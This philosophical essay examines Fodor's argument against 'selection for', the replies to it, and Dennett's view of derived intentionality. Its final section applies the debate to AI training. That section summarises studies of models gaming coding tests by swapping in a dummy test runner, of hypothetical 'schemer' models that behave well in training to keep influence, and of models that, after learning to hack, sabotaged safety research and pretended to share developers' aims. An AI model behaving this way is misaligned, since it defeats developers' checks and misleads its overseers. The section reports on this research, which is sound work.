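3. The difference depends on what would have happened if the two had come apart. Suppose most of the small dark things had been airgun pellets. Frogs that snapped only at flies would have done well, and frogs that snapped at both wouldn't.
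4. Something has to make such claims true, either the intentions of whoever does the selecting or a law about which traits win.
5. Natural selection has no intentions, and there are no such laws.
6. So nothing makes it true that there was selection for one and not the other.

Fodor illustrates the appeal to intentions with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but Granny selects for price because she intends to make money. Mother Nature's intentions could settle the question about frogs in the same way if she existed. Fodor says nobody explains falling objects by a "Granny Gravity" who likes them to accelerate at a certain rate, and he can't see why Mother Nature is a better explanation.

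Fodor rejects laws of selection because the value of a trait depends so much on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide on a green background, but it may also hide the animal from its mates. Fodor accepts that most sciences have laws with exceptions, but he doesn't think there is even a general rule with exceptions that small animals do better than large ones, or the reverse. He compares selection to getting rich, which Genghis Khan, Andrew Carnegie and Liberace did in such different ways that there could hardly be a theory of it.

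Fodor therefore treats explanations of adaptations as historical narratives, like the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for his cavalry. No law connects mud with defeat, but the story may still be true. Fodor wants to give up only "selection for", and doesn't doubt that evolution happened or that we share ancestors with chimpanzees. In 2010 he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*.

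### A third option

Fodor is willing to bet "moderate sums" that a mind and a law are the only options. But in a footnote he discusses a version of Sober's sorting toy that lets through only round pebbles, all of which happen to be red. He accepts that a round green pebble would have got through too, and says this is true because of the toy's structure.

Fodor seems to have found a third option himself, since the structure of a mechanism is neither a mind nor a law of selection. Frogs have mechanisms too, and the chemistry of digestion explains why a metal pellet doesn't nourish a frog, whether or not any frog has ever swallowed one.

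Fodor replies that Darwinian selection always involves competition, while the toy would work the same way with a single marble. The difference is real, but competition explains only why well-fed frogs replace hungry ones. To explain why they were well fed, we need to know what was in the flies, and we could learn that from one frog.

Fodor's own example of Waterloo also counts against him. The mud was both soft and brown, but a historian who blames it for Napoleon's defeat thinks that its softness stopped the cavalry and its colour didn't. So, without appealing to any law of battles, a historical narrative can distinguish between properties that occur together. Fodor says that such narratives don't support claims about what would have happened otherwise. But it is hard to see how the mud could explain the defeat if firmer ground would have made no difference.

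The example of the moths in the wood shows more exactly what kind of fact is at issue. Suppose that every dark moth warms up quickly in the sun and every pale moth slowly, and that dark moths leave three offspring on average and pale ones two. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| Type of moth | Only colour matters | Colour and warmth both matter | Only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
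| Pale, slow to warm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark, slow to warm | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Pale, quick to warm | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Dark, quick to warm | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The wood has never contained moths of the two middle types, so a complete record of births would look the same in all three cases. But in the first case, selection is for dark wings alone. In the second, it is for both properties, with colour contributing four times as much as warmth. In the third, neither property helps without the other, so we can't divide the credit between them, but it is still a fact that the combination caused the moths to do better.

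Which case is real depends on how birds see and how a moth's muscles work. A biologist could investigate by colouring pale wings with a dark dye that reflects heat. There would still be an answer if the moths died out before anyone tried this, though we might never know it.

Fodor imagines a reader who accuses him of "epistemology pretending to be metaphysics", or confusing what we can know with what is so. He thinks there is a lot in this complaint, but answers that good explanations of adaptations don't have to rely on laws. One of his examples suggests that the complaint is right. Small mammals outlasted the dinosaurs, perhaps because they were small enough to steal eggs or because they could tolerate a change of climate after a meteor struck. Fodor can tell a plausible story either way, so we don't know which advantage mattered, but one of them may still have made the difference.

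### Where the replies put the fact

*Mind & Language* published Fodor's paper in 2008 with replies by Sober, Godfrey-Smith and Dennett. Sober locates the fact about which reason selection acted on in the causes of survival and reproduction, as his definition of selection for a trait requires. Godfrey-Smith, who reviewed the 2010 book, also treats the question as one about causes.

Sober also thinks that biology has general laws of selection, such as Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Fodor objects that these models apply only in certain circumstances. This objection is weak, since a law can state the circumstances in which it holds. But Fodor could fairly say that these laws don't help with the frog. We can use a general model to predict what will happen if dark moths leave three offspring and pale ones two, but not to find out whether colour or warmth is responsible. That depends on the causal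 facts about particular birds and moths.

Dennett replied in *Fun and Games in Fantasyland* (2008). He and Fodor had already quarrelled in the *London Review of Books*, in letters reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007). They disagreed about spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces between arches that support a dome, which Gould and Lewontin had used as a model for by-products in biology. Dennett argued that there can't be by-products unless something else is an adaptation, just as there are no spandrels without arches. Fodor answered that he could tell which features of a church were intended and which were by-products because it had an architect, and asked how to tell them apart without one.

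Dennett is right that calling one property a by-product assumes that another was selected for, but this doesn't answer Fodor's question. Sober's reply does, because it explains how one property can be selected for and another be a by-product when nobody has planned either.

Dennett could have accepted that reply, since he cites Sober's distinction himself. But in his 1990 argument about interpretation, he also holds that there is sometimes no single right answer to what a feature is for. If no deeper fact settles that question, he thinks none can settle what a thought means either. When two accounts of a function are both well supported, he thinks we can prefer one as a more useful interpretation, but not as the hidden truth.

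Fodor and Dennett both deny that there is always a fact about what selection favoured a trait for. Fodor thinks biologists should therefore give up the notion of selection for a trait, while Dennett thinks they should keep it but not expect a single answer in every case.

Dennett's claim is easier to accept for some cases than for others. He says the plates of the stegosaurus were more likely for controlling its temperature than for defence. This sounds like an ordinary judgement about a fact that we can't observe. If both explanations had been equally well supported, we would naturally have concluded that we didn't know which was right.

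### Millikan's narrower uncertainty

Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important for understanding minds, but thinks he has made its results too uncertain. She traces the disagreement to whether the intentional stance or the design stance is more basic. Dennett uses the intentional stance to interpret designs, but Millikan thinks we can rely on that stance only because we already assume design.

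She imagines someone who sees a few ink marks on a corner of a sheet of paper that resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be foolish to conclude that the rest of the sheet looks like the rest of Stockholm, unless somebody had drawn the marks as a map. Similarly, if we see an animal do a few sensible things, we have no reason to expect more of them unless something has shaped the animal to behave sensibly. Natural selection, or something it produced, gives us that reason.

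An organism can be well designed without being rational. Tortoises have survived for a very long time by growing shells and pulling in their heads, but they aren't very clever. Millikan therefore thinks biologists can recognize good design without bringing in beliefs and reasoning.

Dennett's doubts about meaning owe something to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine argued that two translators could produce different manuals for the same language that both fit everything its speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one right and the other wrong. This is possible because the meaning of each sentence depends on the meanings of many others, so a translator who translates one sentence differently can compensate by adjusting the translations of the others.

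Millikan argues that nothing like this can happen with selection. Saying that Nature wanted an animal to see and believed that a lens would help only adds a formula to the fact that there is an eye. Nature has no network of beliefs for us to rearrange, so uncertainty about the function of one organ doesn't spread to all the others. Bennett, who is usually sympathetic to Dennett, also thinks Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with any of Dennett's serious interests.

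Millikan allows for local uncertainty. A trait may be a compromise between two functions, as the peacock's tail is between flying and attracting a mate. Selection may push a trait one way during an ice age and another way when the climate warms. A sense organ could be subject to two such pressures, so that its signals are ambiguous between two kinds of information. But in each case we can describe the competing pressures and say roughly how far the ambiguity extends.

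For example, Millikan denies that the signal from the frog's eye means "small dark speck". The fly's darkness helps to trigger the snap of the tongue, but it has no further effect on whether the frog breeds. Getting food is what helps the frog to breed. The signal could still mean "fly", "food for a frog" or "a packet of certain proteins", and she thinks there may be no principled way to choose, since all three describe the same causal process in more or less abstract terms.

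This answer leaves much less undecided than Dennett's. An experiment with nutritious imitation flies would give some reason to prefer "food" to "fly", because the frogs would thrive on them, but it wouldn't establish how abstract the description of the food should be. That vagueness doesn't undermine the claim that frogs snap because snapping feeds them.

### The coin machine in Panama

The frog interests philosophers of mind because it seems able to make mistakes. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it if the signal means "food", but if the signal means "small dark thing", the frog has represented the pellet correctly and only failed to get food. So if selection determines what the signal is for, it might also determine what the signal means, and what thoughts mean in more complicated animals. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic.

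In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) approaches the problem through the "two-bitser", a device in a soft-drink machine that detects American quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and so does a metal slug of the right size and weight. We call the response to the slug a mistake because the people who made and use the machine want it to detect quarters. We can't tell from the device's physical construction alone whether it is a quarter detector that sometimes errs or a reliable detector of quarters and slugs.

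Suppose somebody moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition as an American quarter. The machine goes into Q for either coin, as it always would have. But its new owners want quarter-balboas, so an American quarter now counts as a slug. The meaning of Q has changed without any change inside the machine.

Dennett makes a similar argument about frogs. He imagines scientists rescuing an endangered species of frog and keeping it in a zoo without flies, where the keepers throw food pellets past the frogs. The frogs catch the pellets and flourish, and eventually many of them have never seen a fly. It would be odd to say that all their meals are mistakes. Yet the first frog to catch a pellet had the same eyes and nerves that its ancestors used to catch flies.

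We can say what happened to the frogs without appealing to anyone's intentions. Catching flies explains why their ancestors had the reflex, and catching pellets increasingly explains why their descendants keep it. It may be unclear exactly when the function changed. Millikan accepts that a transition can involve this sort of uncertainty, but considers it temporary and uninteresting. She adds that a trait will often serve both the old function and the new one.

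Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the machine. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. If they call acetylene "glug", they may be making a mistake, or the word may cover both gases. Nothing in their past use of the word decides which, and Dennett sees no reason to think that something deeper in their heads must. The example is a convincing case of undecided meaning, but only within limits, since "glug" clearly doesn't mean "frog".

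### The robot and the sleeper

Many philosophers think that human thoughts have original intentionality, which means that they are about things in their own right. A shopping list has only derived intentionality, because its meaning depends on how people use it. On this view, a computer's intentionality is also derived.

In Dennett's other thought experiment in the essay, someone wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a chamber that keeps the body alive. The chamber needs energy and protection for centuries, and the sleeper can't trust later generations to provide them. One plan is to build the chamber in a good spot, fixed in place like a plant, and hope the spot stays good. The other is to put it inside a robot that can move, look for energy and escape from danger.

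The sleeper can't foresee every problem, so the robot will have to assess its surroundings and make its own plans. It may have to compete or cooperate with other robots built for similar reasons. It may make plans that the sleeper would never have thought of, and it might even come to act against the sleeper's interests. But someone who believes in original intentionality will say that the robot's apparent beliefs and desires still derive from the sleeper's purposes.

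Dennett replies that we are in the same situation if, as Dawkins held, organisms are machines that protect and spread genes. He concludes that our intentionality is derived from that of natural selection, which he calls "just as real" as our own. In a related essay he calls the genes "Unmeant Meaners". People who accept that the robot has no meaning of its own have to say the same about themselves, and those who find that absurd should credit the robot with as much meaning as they have.

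The reaction to the essay surprised Dennett. He writes in *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994) that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But someone can accept that selection shaped our bodies in ways that spread genes and still ask whether genes, or selection, have any meaning from which ours could derive.

### Searle and Dretske

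The philosopher John Searle is one of the best-known defenders of the view that computers have only derived intentionality. He also distinguished both original and derived intentionality from what he called *as-if* intentionality. An example is calling a dry lawn thirsty, although it doesn't want water. Searle argued that as-if intentionality isn't intentionality at all, even of a weaker kind. If behaving as if it had a goal were enough for something to have one, water running downhill would want to reach the bottom.

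This is a serious objection to saying that human meaning derives from the meaning of selection. The words on a shopping list can borrow their meaning from a shopper who has thoughts about milk. But selection has no thoughts, as Dennett insists, so it has no meaning for our thoughts to borrow. Searle's distinction still allows human meaning to have a history. The capacity to think about milk could have arisen because of what brain states did for our ancestors, even though nothing before those states meant anything.

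Fred Dretske, another philosopher who wanted to explain meaning in natural terms, looked for a kind of meaning that animals acquire for themselves. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a state comes to represent something when it gains control over a movement because of what it indicates, and he thought this could happen when an animal learns.

Suppose a toad eats a striped bee, gets stung, and afterwards avoids striped insects. A state in its brain that responds to stripes now prevents it from snapping. The state does this because stripes went with stings in that toad's own life. The toad therefore didn't inherit the state's meaning from its ancestors or receive it from a maker, although toads may have the ability to learn because of selection.

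Dretske's account gives people a good reason to reject the claim that all their meaning is derived, but little reason to deny original meaning to robots. If the sleeper's robot learned to avoid a new danger, its state would have come to control its behaviour in the same way as the toad's did. Dennett wrote several essays against Dretske, including "Do-It-Yourself Understanding", but he might welcome this consequence because it would make humans and robots alike in having some meaning of their own.

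### Nanay's two objections

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), Bence Nanay questions whether selection can do for a mind what a programmer does for a computer. One objection starts from Sober's view that selection can't explain why an individual has a trait. Suppose an animal has sharp teeth because it inherited a mutation that arose in its mother. Its uncle had blunt teeth and died young. The uncle's death helped make sharp teeth more common, but it doesn't explain why this animal has them.

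The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain a trait when changes build up over many generations. For example, selection can make an eye more likely by making its precursors more common. Nanay also admits that Dennett needs to explain only why people in general have minds, not why a particular person does. So this objection does little to weaken Dennett's position.

Nanay's other objection is that selection, unlike a designer's work, isn't enough to explain what something is for. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles because someone designed it to do that. To say that a person's heart is for pumping because earlier hearts were selected for pumping, we need a reason to count all of them as hearts. We can't use their shape, since hearts differ between species and some are malformed. If we count them as hearts because they all have the function of pumping, we have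 assumed what we wanted to explain.

For Nanay, common ancestry doesn't settle which traits are of the same kind either. An eagle's wing and the front leg of an ancient amphibian descend from the same structure, but he thinks they are clearly different kinds of trait. The two animals' eyes are just as distantly related, yet they do seem to be the same kind of trait. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, he argues, because we can't say what counts as recent without looking at function again.

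This argument may require more than Dennett needs. We can trace the eagle's forelimbs back through its ancestors without first deciding which of them were wings. At some stages forelimbs helped animals to walk, and at later stages they helped them to fly. Flying has kept the eagle's forelimbs as they are in more recent generations, so flying is their function now. This account relies on the effects earlier limbs had, not on a prior claim about what they were for. It is somewhat vague about how recent those generations must be, but it isn't circular.

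Nanay's argument shows that selection, unlike a programmer, gives things functions only in retrospect. But Nanay concludes only that Dennett hasn't found a way to avoid looking at how computers work, not that they can't think.

### What the argument needs from Mother Nature

Whether Dennett's conclusion requires an agent depends on what he means by "derived". If he means that our thoughts get their content from something that already had content, as a shopping list does from a shopper, then his argument works only if Mother Nature is a real agent with purposes of her own. Otherwise, Searle's objection succeeds. But if she is a real agent, we have explained one kind of meaning by assuming another, and we can still ask where her intentionality came from.

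"Derived" might also mean only that the content of our thoughts depends on what earlier brain states did and why they persisted. This reading requires no agent, only that selection gives organs their functions, which von Bülow, Sober and Millikan could all accept. It would still surprise someone who thought people could discover what a thought means just by looking inward. But it would be misleading to compare us to the shopping list, because a list gets its meaning from its writer, and there was nobody to give the first meaningful thoughts theirs.

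Dennett's remarks about robots favour the version without an agent. In the 1990 paper he considers a robot that has done something ambiguous. We could ask its designers what they intended, but they may have lost the plans, or the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they can't follow. He thinks we may then understand its internal states better than they do by considering what works for it in its present environment. If the designers' intentions aren't decisive even for a robot, we can compare ourselves with robots without inventing a designer for ourselves.

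An account of functions does not yet explain the contents of human thoughts. Fodor asks whether evolution made parents care about their children or about spreading their genes, since either concern could have led them to look after their children in the same way. Whether parents love adopted children is evidence about what they want now, but not about what selection favoured. A theory on which selection fixes the content of a desire has to explain how selection could favour one desire over another that always had the same effects.

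The mechanism used to answer Fodor's question about frogs doesn't obviously help here, because the two desires might have had the same effect on a parent's reproduction, whereas a pellet and a fly have different effects in a frog's stomach. Bennett's proposal to look at how a creature behaves in many different situations seems more promising, and it doesn't depend on Mother Nature or a history of selection.

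Dennett argues that because our thoughts derive their meaning from natural selection, no deeper facts fix what they mean. This inference needs a further premise, that the functions their meaning depends on are indeterminate. If Millikan is right, most of these functions are fairly definite, so a thought could get its meaning entirely from selection and still mean one thing rather than another.

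## What the dispute implies for saying that AI training has goals

Training adjusts the large set of numbers, called parameters, on which an AI model's behaviour depends. People who build models often say that training "wants" a model to be helpful, or "wants" it to pass a test and doesn't care how. They may mean that the developers want this, or that passing the test improves the score used in training, whatever the developers intended. Someone who took the comparison with Mother Nature seriously might even mean that the training process is an agent with its own goal. None of these claims entails that the trained model wants to pass the test, though it is easy to confuse them with that claim.

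### What a training step does

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Developers measure its errors with a loss, a number that is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the word that actually came next. If *θ* stands for the parameters and *L*(*θ*) for the loss, one step of training is

*θ′* = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*).

The gradient, ∇*L*(*θ*), lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the small number *η* sets the step size. Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1, and its loss is (*θ* − 3)². The gradient is −4, so if *η* is 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56.

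Sometimes developers have no correct answer for the model to copy but can score its attempts, for example by running tests on the code it writes. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt *a* and receives a reward *R*. A simple version of the update is

*θ′* = *θ* + *η*(*R* − *b*)∇log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a*).

Here *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a*) is the probability the model gave to that attempt, and *b* is the average reward for comparable attempts. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above that average and less likely if it scores below.

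This second kind of update resembles natural selection quite closely. Suppose a model can respond to a coding problem either honestly or with a reward hack, which is a way of getting a high score without doing the intended task. It hacks with probability *p*, and its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds of hacking. The average change in that parameter is then

*ηp*(1 − *p*)(*R*<sub>hack</sub> − *R*<sub>honest</sub>).

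The rule for the moths in the wood has a similar form. In each generation the share of dark moths rises by *p*(1 − *p*)(*W*<sub>D</sub> − *W*<sub>P</sub>), divided by the average number of offspring. In both cases the change is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Selection can't spread a colour that no moth has, and training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. Researchers studying hacking therefore often give the model hints about possible hacks. At the other extreme, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that their models almost stopped changing once nearly every attempt was a hack, because no attempt was then better than the rest.

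The processes differ in other ways.

| | Natural selection | Training on a loss | Training on a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Shares of types in a population | One set of parameters | One set of parameters |
| Source of improvements | Mutations that arise regardless of need | A calculated step | The model's varied attempts, then a calculated step |
| Standard of success | Reproduction, which nobody chose | A loss that people chose | A reward that people chose |

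Training has side effects that selection lacks, because all its updates act on one set of parameters. When dark wings spread among moths, the colour of beetles does not change. But a language model uses many of the same parameters for writing code and for conversation, so an update that makes a coding hack more likely can also change how the model answers a question about its aims.

Calculating a direction makes training much faster than selection but gives it no more foresight. The gradient describes only the slope at the current parameters, so training, like the ball rolling downhill, may come to rest in a hollow. The difference in the last row of the table matters most for Dennett's idea, because people chose the standard used in training and usually had a reason for their choice.

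### Reasons that designers had and reasons that nobody had

Developers who reward a model for code that passes tests do so because they want working code. That reason isn't free-floating, because somebody had it before training began. Other reasons fit Dennett's account better. For example, networks trained to recognize objects in photographs commonly develop parts that respond to edges. These parts are useful because edges often mark where one object ends and another begins, and this usefulness explains why training produced them. The explanation doesn't require the developers to have thought of edge detectors or the network to represent why they are useful.

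Reward hacks are harder to classify. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a range of coding tasks. In one group of tasks, they varied the tests to prevent any single trick from defeating them all. Both models still got around them all by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

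The researchers hadn't thought of this trick, so its rationale was not theirs. But GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked, and then wrote at length about ways to do it. If that text helped produce the hack, the model represented the reason for it, unlike the bird that feigns a broken wing. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, so its hack is a better candidate for a free-floating rationale, although a model may represent a reason without writing it out.

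In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett treated deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a bottom-up way of producing designs, more like evolution than traditional engineering. He thought the resulting systems were competent without comprehension, and he wanted people to use them as tools and not mistake them for colleagues. In his 2023 *Atlantic* essay, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, he warned that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance toward a machine that talks sensibly. So he didn't think we should take the stance every time we are tempted to.

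These remarks are mostly about trained systems, but it is fairly safe to infer that Dennett would also have let us ask what training "saw" in an edge detector, just as he let biologists ask what Mother Nature saw in an eye. He could add that training, unlike selection, has a standard that a mind actually chose.

Von Bülow, Godfrey-Smith and Okasha were writing about evolution, so we also have to infer their views on training. Von Bülow's selection stance fits reward-based training well, since the process persistently favours whatever scores highly. But his objection to taking the design stance toward selection doesn't apply to training, because engineers choose the loss, the data and the step size to work together. We can say that training is *for* lowering the loss in the same sense that a typewriter is for typing.

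His argument that Mother Nature can't be mistaken is also weaker for AI training. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small sample of the data, and the estimate can point the wrong way, so that a step raises the loss on the data as a whole. A reward can also be wrong, for example when faulty tests accept bad code. These are real errors, but we can explain them without crediting the training process with beliefs, just as we can explain the coin detector's acceptance of a slug.

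Godfrey-Smith accepted ordinary causal words such as "suppress", so he should accept saying that a reward "reinforces" a behaviour. He would probably object to assuming that everything a model does serves some hidden agenda. Models trained the same way from different random starting points can turn out quite different, and some of what they do is left over from earlier training. Okasha, who separated the products of selection from the process, would presumably let us treat a trained model as an agent where its behaviour has enough unity of purpose, but he would be much less willing to treat the training process as one.

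### Two formal tests for agents

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's physical and intentional stances and leave the design stance aside. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve some goal. If *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is its probability averaged over the possible devices, then the probability that the system is an agent is

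*M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>),

provided that the observer began by thinking the two equally likely.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while the devices react only to what is in front of them and to their own last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability under each description, so a lower number means a better explanation.

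| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The fourth row assumes an agent that can change its mind. With a fixed goal, the figure would have been 92.1, and the comparison would have favoured the device. Allowing goal changes can't rescue every agent description, because each change lowers the probability the description gives to the behaviour. A triangle that changed goals at every step would therefore look less like an agent. The defenders of Mother Nature applied no such penalty when they adjusted her foresight or her attitude to risk to fit each new case.

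Orseau and colleagues don't apply their test to a training process, but we can ask what result it would give. The inputs are data or scored attempts, and the outputs are parameter changes. The update formula predicts every change exactly and takes only a few lines of code. The hypothesis that training wants a low loss is also short, but it predicts only the general direction of change unless we add the formula. The test should therefore strongly favor the device description.

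The test can give a different result for a trained model than for the process that trained it. One example from Orseau and colleagues is the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very simple. We could also describe the network briefly as whatever a certain training program produces, but we would have to repeat the whole of training to get a prediction from that description. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute. With such a penalty, the test would favour treating the trained network as an agent and the process that made it as a device.

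Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach almost the opposite result. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their main example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese, which is usually on the right. If we moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

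A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, since most trained systems would behave differently only if someone retrained them in a changed environment. So the training process counts as an agent, while the trained system, whose parameters no longer change, generally doesn't.

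Passing this test seems to give only weak support to the claim that training has goals, because the test is very easy to pass. Natural selection should pass it too, since selection starts to favour pale moths if the bark in the wood turns pale. Passing shows that a process is sensitive to what works. Von Bülow and Sober already accept that selection has this sensitivity, and neither thinks it gives selection beliefs.

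The result for trained systems may also be out of date for language models. A chatbot's parameters stay fixed while people use it, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues consider humans clear examples of agents partly because we can easily explain such changes to them in words. A current chatbot can sometimes meet that standard without retraining.

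Their results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their reward. A detailed diagram of such a system contains two agents, because the actor is trying to follow the critic's advice and the critic is trying to predict accurately. A coarser diagram of the same system contains only one agent.

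*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work and criticizes it. One of its objections is that the mouse counts as an agent only if the researcher includes certain variables in the diagram, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure based on how well we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal. This is closer to Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) keeps a looser form of the earlier definition, which it calls "functional agency" and distinguishes from agency that involves experience.

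The tests give different results because they serve different purposes. Someone who wants the shortest useful prediction of behaviour should usually treat the training process as a device. An explanation of how a system came to fit its task has to include training, but it doesn't depend on the process having a goal beyond the one its designers gave it.

### From reward to desire

Whether or not the training process has goals, we still need to know what the trained model wants, if it wants anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective that training uses to adjust a model from an objective that the model might come to pursue itself. Evolution was one of their illustrations. Selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who want many other things and often use contraception.

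In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a model trained by reward will want reward. On his account, reward shapes a model as a chisel shapes a statue, which doesn't want to be chiselled. The model may end up with whatever habits happened to come before the rewards.

In the same year, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simple demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else after training, the system often avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and went to the end. It had kept its abilities but seems not to have been trying to get the coin. When the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training levels, the system ran past the coin much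 less often.

The case resembles the example of the frog snapping at small dark things, but here we can settle what earned the reward by reading the game's code. The system earned its reward by touching the coin, not by reaching the wall. Fodor's question about what selection acted on therefore has a definite answer, but we can't infer from it what the system learned to pursue, which the researchers discovered only by moving the coin.

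In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to work out which motivations training is likely to produce. They study "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence what it does. A pattern is selected if it leads to behaviour that increases its own influence. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. They use the word only to predict what the model will do, and don't claim that the model contains a part structured like a desire.

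They apply this to a coding model that earns reward both for passing tests and for pleasing an automated judge. Three sorts of motivation would do equally well in training:

- The model might seek reward, or something very close to it, for its own sake.
- It might have some unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training so as to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal. They call such a model a schemer.
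- It might have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass tests when there are tests and wanting to please the judge when there is a judge.

All of these could produce the same behaviour in training, so we can't tell from the rewards which one to expect. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, in which we combine new evidence with how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. The large number of possible long-term goals makes schemers more likely, but the effort they have to spend reasoning about why they should behave well makes them less likely. A model that starts out imitating people may keep many human habits that were never the best way to earn reward. The motives the developers intended may also persist, although a flawed reward puts them at a disadvantage because a model could score higher by breaking instructions.

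Developers also test a model before releasing it and may retrain it if they dislike the results, which adds another round of selection by a different standard. A model that always takes the highest available reward might do well in training and then fail a test in which developers reward it for doing something harmful.

This way of thinking treats the products of training as if they had aims and treats training itself as selection, so it doesn't need to personify training as Dennett personifies natural selection with "Mother Nature". It inherits a problem from the gene's-eye view, since it is no easier to say how many cognitive patterns a model contains than how many genes are competing in a population. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, says the most important thing this approach omits is the possibility that a model might change its motives by reflecting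 on them.

### Same behaviour, different instructions

If reward determined a model's goals, two models rewarded for the same behaviour should end up with the same goals. Researchers can test this by keeping the rewarded behaviour the same and changing the instructions the model is given during training.

In 2025 two groups developed inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model for a bad behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits. But when every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English and often still used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect.

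The other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained a small model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. They added an instruction to the training prompts asking for code that passed the given test and failed on everything else. When tested without that instruction, the model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

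The method also worked against sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews. But it was sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. For example, if a model gives a Spanish word a 1% chance, its loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training pushes hard to make Spanish more likely. If an instruction has already raised the chance to 99%, the loss is only about 0.01 and the model has almost nothing left to learn. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations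 from 0.57 to 0.90.

These experiments gave the model examples to copy, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested the idea with rewards. They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its instructions or in training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where it could cheat. Once the model had learned to hack, it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow fault leads to much broader bad behaviour.

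Changing one line of the instructions to present hacking as acceptable reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were nearly the same with both instructions, so even with a complete record of which behaviour earned reward, we could not have predicted what else the model would do.

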